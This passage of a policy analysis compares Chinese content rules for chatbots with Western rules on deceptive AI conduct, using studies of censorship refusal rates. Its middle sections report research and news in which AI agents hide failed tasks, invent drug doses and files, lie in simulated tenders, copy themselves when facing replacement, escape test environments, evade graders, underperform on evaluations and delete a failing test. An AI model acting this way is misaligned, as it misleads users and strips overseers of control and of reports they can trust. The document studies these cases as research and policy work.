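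*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) separates several things that a compliance score combines. In 2023 and 2025, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

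When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

The researchers also counted answers that were "completely inaccurate", meaning they left out the key parts of the correct answer. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, while the American models ranged from 6% to 10%. BaiChuan's rate was only about 8%, perhaps because it refused many questions it might have got wrong.

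DeepSeek's 22% is not a rate of false statements, because the category includes three kinds of answer. The table adds refusal for comparison.

| Response | Example from a Chinese model |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model apologises and says it can provide only objective information |
| Challenge to the question | Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, it replies that no official information describes him as one |
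| Omission | Asked about internet censorship, it describes lawful management of the internet and leaves out the Great Firewall |
| False statement | It describes Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist |

A refusal at least shows readers that something is missing. The answer about internet censorship is more like the savings app's reply about its fund, because a reader who didn't already know about the Great Firewall would have no reason to look further. The answer about Liu is false, and a provider that took the accuracy duty in the Interim Measures seriously would have to correct it. But a full and truthful answer about his demands for political reform could break the stricter ban on political content.

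Counting only explicit refusals understates the restriction, because it misses answers that deflect or give qualified help. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that such answers made up 23% of responses to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

Refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether 19 models will help with information operations, which are organised campaigns to spread misleading content. Models from two Chinese labs agreed to help less often than most Western ones. To find out why, the researchers added 50 claims that criticise China but have a factual basis, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They concluded that political censorship partly explained why the Chinese models helped less often. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, helped with 83% of the claims critical of China and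 70% of harmless ones.

### Language, training data or regulation

Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than regulation. Decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese-language internet, so a model trained on that text might not know about a banned protest. If that were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less in English than in Chinese. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

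A second test used 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects people can discuss in China. The gap between the two groups of models shrank considerably. If weaker technology or customers' preference for cautious chatbots explained the gap, it should have been about as large on these questions. The test is weaker evidence against training data as the explanation, because the most sensitive subjects are also the ones most likely to be missing from Chinese text.

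*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) offers better evidence that missing knowledge is not the whole cause. It found that models which all detected the same political content responded to it very differently, from factual answers to refusals and propaganda. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese, even though their English answers showed they had learned the facts. This language effect is stronger than Pan and Xu's results suggest, so the choice of models and questions probably matters a good deal.

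Missing knowledge does explain some refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures from different regions and sometimes counted a response as a refusal because the model said it didn't know the person. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But Russian models had very high refusal rates in Russian, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. A refusal in Chinese is therefore weak evidence of Chinese censorship without a comparison, such as how often non-Chinese models refuse the same question in Chinese.

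The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu studied came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused much less often than the later Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say they have not established causation. Regulation is still the most likely main cause of the political refusals, because the official tests require a model to refuse at least 95% of certain questions.

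### Accuracy outside politics

There is much less evidence on ordinary factual errors. The closest measurement is in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested six Chinese and five American models on 200 tasks in subjects such as medicine, economics and law. The researchers designed every task so that something would go wrong. In one type, an agent had to download a document and answer a question about it, but had no download tool.

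The "hallucinated-answer rate" for these tasks was 91% to 100% among the Chinese models and 92% to 100% among the American ones. These rates apparently cover only cases in which the agent had already failed to report the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 100% although it left the failed download unreported in only 30% of tasks. The rates show that agents which don't report a missing source nearly always invent an answer, but they don't measure how often a chatbot gets simple facts wrong, such as a museum's closing time.

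Neither this measurement nor Pan and Xu's can isolate the effect of regulation. Chinese and American developers also differ in their training data, computing power and methods, and the tests compare models of different sizes and ages.

### Agents that hide failure

In September 2026 Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many of which researchers designed to expose failures. American models behaved similarly. The reporters found no evidence that an agent running on a Chinese model had escaped to the wider internet by itself or avoided a shutdown.

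One of the studies was by Guo and colleagues, who work mainly at Chinese universities and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with two co-authors from Alibaba. They say "upward deception" occurs when an agent's final report to the user shows that a task succeeded but the full record of what the agent did shows that it failed.

This definition could cover the coding agent's accurate but misleading report, because it doesn't require proof that a model intended to deceive or that any sentence in the report was false. In the experiment, an agent counted as honest if it disclosed the problem or even hinted that a document it had made was synthetic.

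Averaging the paper's results for each model gives the following rates:

| What the agent did | Six Chinese models | Five American models |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report that it couldn't open a file | 73.8% | 49.0% |
| Did not report that a file lacked the answer | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| Used another file without saying so | 67.5% | 37.0% |
| Did not report a failed download | 81.7% | 60.5% |
| Fabricated the file it couldn't download | 30.0% | 13.0% |

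The Chinese models did worse on every measure, which the news reports don't mention. But so few models were tested that a single one can change an average a lot. Llama 3.1 used the other file in only 2.5% of cases, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 65%, more often than either DeepSeek model. The averages don't support the idea that content rules make a model more honest, but they are too weak to show that the rules make it less honest.

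The agents' logs show that many of these cases differ from ordinary hallucination. One agent searched for the dose of a blood-thinning drug, recorded that it had found none and then gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation. Others made up whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names and analysed them as if they were real.

Guo and colleagues think that developers train models to give complete, helpful-looking answers, and that agents treat error messages as minor obstacles. Their follow-up tests support this. When they stopped requiring a fixed answer format, DeepSeek's rate of unreported failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. Instructing models to report problems and not to guess also reduced deception, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5.

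### False claims in a mock tender

In the second main experiment, from *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent received a private description of what it could really offer. Another model played the client and saw only the bids, while an auditing model compared the bids with the private descriptions.

Nobody told the agents to lie in the main version of the test, but Qwen3-Max-Preview and Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. The three American models ranged from 86% to 94%. The agents then reviewed an earlier session, rewrote their strategy and bid again. Qwen's share of wins rose from 8% to 44%, and the other models also won more often.

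Deception also increased, though press accounts are unclear about how much. Stan (2026), in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals*, writes that the number of lies rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. That figure is the increase in the share of conversational turns containing a deceptive claim. The share of sessions with at least one false claim was already high, so it rose by only 4 to 8 points for the Chinese models.

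Ying and colleagues argue that the false claims were deliberate, because the agents' written reflections often described a decision to deceive. This is some evidence that the agents were not simply confused, although a model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable. The researchers also acknowledge that a text simulation leaves out reputation, which might restrain a real bidder, and that an automated auditor can miss subtle manipulation. The setting is still plausible, since the Chinese government's May 2026 guidelines list bidding and tendering among the possible uses of agents.

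Other cases involve loss of control more than false claims. Stan reports that Fudan University researchers found that a system running Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copied itself to another computer after learning that its operators would replace it. ROME, an agent with links to Alibaba, connected to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. DeepSeek disclosed in September 2026 that agents in its training system had tried to fake requests from users. The American firm Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

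Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese companies might not report incidents publicly. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, he also said that American developers run clearly more voluntary safety tests. A low number of known Chinese incidents is therefore poor evidence that Chinese agents are safer.

### High content scores alongside deception

Several models took part in all three of the main tests, though sometimes in different versions:

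| Model | Complied with Chinese content rules | Did not report that it couldn't open a file | Made a false claim in the tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 96.8% | 97.5% | 88% |
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | 65.0% to 70.0% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95.7% (GPT-5.1) | 62.5% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 50.0% | 90% |

Kimi K2 is the clearest example. It would comfortably pass a test with a 90% threshold, yet it almost never admitted that it couldn't open a file. Both results are possible because the tests measure different things. A content assessor reads the answer, but to catch the invented drug dose they would also need the log showing that the agent had found none. To catch a false bid, they would need the bidder's private description.

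Content rules could make deception worse. A developer that trains a model to deny knowing about a forbidden subject is training it to misreport what it knows, and the misreporting might spread to other tasks. The rules could also reduce deception if checking answers made developers more careful in general. American models behave similarly despite being trained without China's political bans, which suggests that the bans are not a complete explanation for deception. The poor results of Chinese models in Guo and colleagues' tests are evidence against a large benefit from the rules.

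Training aimed directly at deception looks more promising. When the file they had to download didn't exist, the six Chinese models hid the problem in 52.5% to 82.5% of cases, while GPT-5 never did. Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5's result to OpenAI's specific measures against deception. But GPT-5 still concealed most failures to open a file, so the training had not carried over to every situation.

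To measure the effect of China's rules, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the required content training and one without, and give both the same deception tests. None of these studies did that. Regulators could much more easily check whether a particular agent hides its failures, by disabling one of its tools and comparing the agent's report with its log. Version 3.0 of the Framework already lists deceptive behaviour as a risk, but no binding Chinese rule requires this kind of test.

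## Chinese content duties and Western rules on deceptive conduct compared

China's Interim Measures deal mainly with what a chatbot produces, while the main Western rules on deception deal with how a company or model affects people's beliefs. The difference matters most for answers that are true but misleading, which European and American law can cover more easily, and for true statements about politics, which only the Chinese rules ban. It matters much less for ordinary hallucinations, because the European Commission excuses them on nearly the same conditions as the Hangzhou Internet Court did. California has a binding rule on models that deceive their own developers, but it applies only when the deception indicates a possible catastrophe.

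### The wording of four Western rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the system does so with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The impairment must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to.

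The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only in systems meant to change behaviour, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The final text added deceptive techniques and the words "or the effect", so a company can now break the rule without intending to influence anyone.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but left this ban in force. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains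 much of what the ban means in practice, but the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted.

The EU's code of practice is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists deception among the possible causes. It describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, and defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition of deception includes a model that notices it is being tested and underperforms.

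The code's chairs explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page that the code is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. According to the timetable in Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties for new models since August 2026 and will be able to for older ones from August 2027.

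The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, deception requires a "representation, omission or practice" that is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The test applies to every kind of business and does not mention AI.

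California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or other harm, and the other is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

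A catastrophe here is, roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

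### Five points of comparison

| Rule | What officials judge | Whose act | Is intent needed? | What harm? | Unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: accuracy duty | Efforts to make content accurate and reliable | Provider | No | None | No |
| China: ban on illegal content | The content | Provider or user | Not mentioned | None, but false information must also be harmful | No |
| China: ban on emotional manipulation | How a companion service obtained a decision | Provider | Not mentioned | Harm to the user's lawful rights and interests | No |
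| EU: Article 5(1)(a) | A technique and its effect on a decision | Provider or deployer | No | Significant harm, actual or likely | Research is exempt; internal use may count |
| EU: code of practice | The model's behaviour and the developer's handling of risk | Model and developer | No | A large-scale ("systemic") risk | Partly |
| US: FTC test | A claim, omission or practice | Company | No | Detriment, which follows if the point is material | Only through what the company tells consumers |
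| California: SB 53 | Deception of the developer | Model; the developer must report it | Unclear | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

Intent matters less in the Western rules than their wording suggests. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator can use proof that a company planned to distort behaviour but does not need it. The European Commission reads even "purposefully manipulative" as covering techniques that objectively aim to undermine free choice, whatever the company's staff intended. A model may learn such techniques from its training data, or because they raise its scores in training. The FTC also does not have to show that a company meant to mislead its customers. SB 53 is less clear, because its deception provision requires that the model deceive its developer "to subvert" controls but gives no test for establishing a model's purpose.

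According to the Commission, the ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. A provider's efforts matter in a similar way under the Chinese accuracy duty.

The rules differ more on who deceives. China's Interim Measures treat the provider as the producer of whatever its chatbot generates. The EU ban applies to providers and to deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally, but the Commission accepts that the system itself may deceive people. Under SB 53, the developer is the one deceived and must also report the deception.

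Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act sets a high threshold for harm. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. Officials have to consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable its victims are. The European Commission also wants them to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The FTC only has to show that a misleading claim would probably change a consumer's choice. A Chinese provider can breach the accuracy duty without harming anybody.

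Chinese and Western rules differ most on unreleased models, which the Interim Measures do not cover. The AI Act exempts experiments on unreleased systems, even with deceptive stimuli, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company may also lose the exemption by using its own system internally, since it may then have "put it into service". The code of practice goes further, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition. Companies that sign it commit to deciding whether to continue developing a model given its risks, and to reporting to the AI Office before they release it. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model moves its own weights out of secure storage.

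SB 53 covers unreleased models most directly. A developer's published safety framework must explain how it governs internal use of its frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and the developer must send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. American state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose, as Perez points out, but give officials no power to interrupt a running system, so California could learn about a deceptive model within 15 days but would have no authority under SB 53 to switch it off.

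The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that the deception clause could be hard to apply. According to Perez, the agents also tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. The exception for tests might not have helped OpenAI, because the company was testing hacking ability rather than trying to elicit deception. Officials would have had to decide whether fooling a scorer amounts to subverting the developer's monitoring, and whether it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

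### Five examples

The table applies the AI rules above, and the FTC's general test, to five cases.

| Example | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a university campus | Allowed if the provider took effective measures | Probably allowed if the provider warned users and built in safeguards | Allowed, unless the company advertised its answers as reliable |
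| A savings app reports a fund's growth and omits its frozen withdrawals | Probably allowed | Banned if significant harm is likely | Deceptive |
| A chatbot accurately describes the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| A companion says it will suffer if the user cancels, and she pays for a year she can't afford | Banned if renewing was unreasonable and harmed her interests | Banned only if the harm is significant | Possibly deceptive |
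| A model deliberately fails a test of its hacking ability | No binding rule | Signatories of the code must guard against it; a ban is possible if significant harm is likely | Reportable in California, within narrow limits |

The Hangzhou chatbot that invented a university campus would probably not have broken Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. The European Commission writes that a system which "incidentally" presents false information may not count as deceptive. It is referring to cases where the provider told users about the system's limitations, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields. These conditions are close to the Hangzhou court's. The Commission may be slightly stricter, because it names education as a sensitive field and the user was asking about a university application. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions only the warning to users, which makes the exception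 sound broader than it is.

The FTC would look at what the company had promised. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general text. A company that boasted about its chatbot's accuracy could face a similar case, but one wrong answer would hardly be enough to justify one.

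Conduct-based rules work best in the case of the savings app. The FTC's test explicitly covers omissions, and frozen withdrawals would matter to anyone choosing a fund. The European Commission cites a 2013 Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. Article 5(1)(a) still requires significant harm, such as losing access to one's retirement savings. For smaller losses, the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices is more useful, because a regulator only has to show that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

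The app's customer would have some protection in China too. Article 20 of China's consumer protection law requires businesses to give true and complete information about their products, and bans false or misleading publicity. Neither that law nor the FTC's test is specific to AI, so comparing China's AI rules with America's general consumer law makes China look weaker on statements that are true but misleading than it is.

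None of the four Western rules prohibits an accurate account of the 1989 killings. They also do little about a chatbot that, when asked about the killings, makes true remarks about economic reform and leaves out the deaths. No purchase depends on the answer, so the FTC would struggle to call the omission material, and the user suffers no significant harm.

The code of practice comes closest, because a model trained to leave out certain events might "systematically produce false beliefs". A developer offering such a model in Europe could have to assess it as a manipulation risk, but only if the model were powerful enough to fall under the code and the omission were part of a strategic attempt to influence large populations or important decision-makers.

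China's manipulation clause and Article 5(1)(a) are most alike in the case of the pleading companion, because both require a manipulative technique, a decision it leads to and a resulting harm. The Commission's example is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. An unaffordable subscription is a much less serious harm, so the Chinese clause is easier to apply, since it requires only harm to the user's lawful interests. But its highest fine is 200,000 yuan, far below Europe's €35 million.

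According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU ban does not cover an open appeal to emotion if the system gives accurate information. A system that says "I will suffer" is unlikely to meet that condition, but one that says "all our conversations will be gone" might. The FTC could treat the claim of suffering as a false representation, though the company might reply that no reasonable adult would believe it.

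A model that fails a hacking test on purpose deceives its evaluators rather than its customers. China addresses this only in version 3.0 of the Framework, which is voluntary. The EU's code is more specific. Its signatories must use testing methods that reduce the risk of deception, such as fine-tuning a model to bring out its full abilities, and must normally bring in outside evaluators. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The code also suggests giving evaluators access to the model's recorded reasoning where appropriate.

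Under the Commission's guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) may also prohibit a system that stops misbehaving while someone evaluates it and starts again afterwards, if significant harm is likely. This reading stretches an article about distorting people's decisions. It works only if the evaluators count as the people misled and their approval of the system as the distorted decision.

Under this clause of SB 53, a developer doesn't have to report a model's deception if it found the deception in a test designed to elicit it. If it discovers the same behaviour during routine monitoring, it may have to report it. The exception avoids penalising developers for testing their models for deception, but it also lets them withhold a serious finding from the state. They have less freedom to mislead the public about the finding, because SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic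 risk.

### Arguments for each kind of rule

Content-based rules are much easier to enforce than rules on deceptive conduct. An official can compare the museum chatbot's answer with the sign on the museum's door, without investigating anyone's intentions or how visitors reacted. Providers can run thousands of test questions before launch. These rules can also protect people nobody was trying to persuade. A false report of a burst dam causes the same panic whether it began as a prank or a hallucination, and a rule limited to deceptive techniques would probably miss the hallucination.

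A test of content can't distinguish an error from a lie, because it marks both as wrong. It also marks true but misleading statements as correct. A regulator that relied on Kimi K2's high compliance score would therefore not learn how often the model hides its failures.

Content rules also give the state a say in what counts as false, as with the "mainstream perception" test in China's national standard. The accuracy and censorship requirements are separate clauses, so a country could in principle adopt one without the other. In China, however, the same regulator enforces both, and when they conflict, a provider has more to fear from breaking the political ban.

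Conduct-based rules don't restrict unpopular truths and can cover deliberate half-truths, but they require more evidence. The Commission lists four conditions for Article 5(1)(a). The Future of Privacy Forum counts the causal link as a fifth and finds parts of the test highly subjective. In the example of the companion that pleads with a user not to cancel, a regulator would have to show that the plea was a manipulative technique, that it appreciably impaired the user's judgement, that she would otherwise have cancelled, and that paying did her significant harm. The company would hold most of the relevant records.

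*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google study, measures how often a model uses manipulative cues and, separately, how it affects the people who talk to it. These two measurements suit Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which requires both a technique and an effect. But the method needs human participants and realistic conversations, while a provider can check for banned keywords with software alone.

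Personalised manipulation makes the evidence even harder to collect. Regulators would normally consider how a technique affects an average member of the targeted group, but an AI companion may use an argument that works on only one person. The Commission allows regulators to examine such cases from that person's point of view. This is fairer to the victim but makes much more work for regulators.

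### Accuracy rules in Europe and the United States

The contrast between Chinese content rules and Western conduct rules has large exceptions. For example, Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), imposes an accuracy duty that does not require proof of an intent to mislead. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and organisations must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

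The Austrian privacy group noyb has relied on this duty in complaints about hallucinations. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date. In March 2025 it filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The crime was invented, but ChatGPT had his home town and the number and sex of his children right. The case closely resembles that of the Nanjing lawyer to whom Baidu falsely attributed a criminal record, although the lawyer sued for defamation.

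European data protection authorities take a stricter view of warnings than the Hangzhou court did. Their taskforce on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that telling users about possible errors helps with transparency but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. That principle is much narrower than China's content rule, however, because it covers only information about identifiable people and so would not apply to an error about a museum's closing time.

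A new EU directive on defective products will also treat software as a product from 9 December 2026. Makers can then be liable for some kinds of damage without being at fault, a rule the Hangzhou court refused to apply to chatbots. The user in that case would probably have lost in Europe too, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely economic loss. Lawyers may also dispute whether a wrong answer is a defect, since the directive does not treat information in itself as a product.

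The American exception concerns government purchasing. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under the truth-seeking principle, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

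The truth-seeking principle doesn't mention reasonable efforts, so its wording is closer to China's abandoned draft of April 2023 than to the final Interim Measures. But its reach is far smaller, because the order works through government contracts, which an agency can end at the vendor's expense, and does not govern chatbots offered to the public. A developer can refuse government business and still operate, while a Chinese provider must accept Article 4 to serve the Chinese public. The objection to state-defined truth still applies to the order, since it lets officials judge what counts as truth and what counts as ideology, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma.

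The neutrality principle is partly a rule about conduct, because it depends on what the developer intended and whether users can find out. A presidential order of December 2025 further mixed rules about conduct and content. It told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs", so a rule about deceptive conduct would protect particular content.

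### Content bans in Europe and conduct rules in China

The EU has also put a content-based ban in Article 5, which contains its ban on deception. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes two prohibitions added to the article from 2 December 2026, one of which covers AI systems that create or manipulate intimate material without consent. An official applying this ban considers what the system makes and does not have to show that anyone was deceived or made a bad decision.

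China's 2026 ban on emotional manipulation is binding, but TC260 has no power to enforce its Framework against companies that ignore it. Version 3.0 of the Framework distinguishes hallucination from the deception of evaluators, much as the EU's code lists a tendency to hallucinate separately from a tendency to deceive. The EU's AI Office can enforce the duties behind that code.

China's non-binding texts go further than the Western rules when an AI agent misleads its own users without causing serious harm. The coding agent that deleted a failing test caused no significant harm and no catastrophic risk, so neither Article 5(1)(a) nor SB 53 would cover it. The FTC protects consumers, but the agent misled its own engineers. The right to know in China's May 2026 guidelines on agents would cover it. If that right became binding, the engineers would not have to prove that the agent meant to hide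 the deletion.
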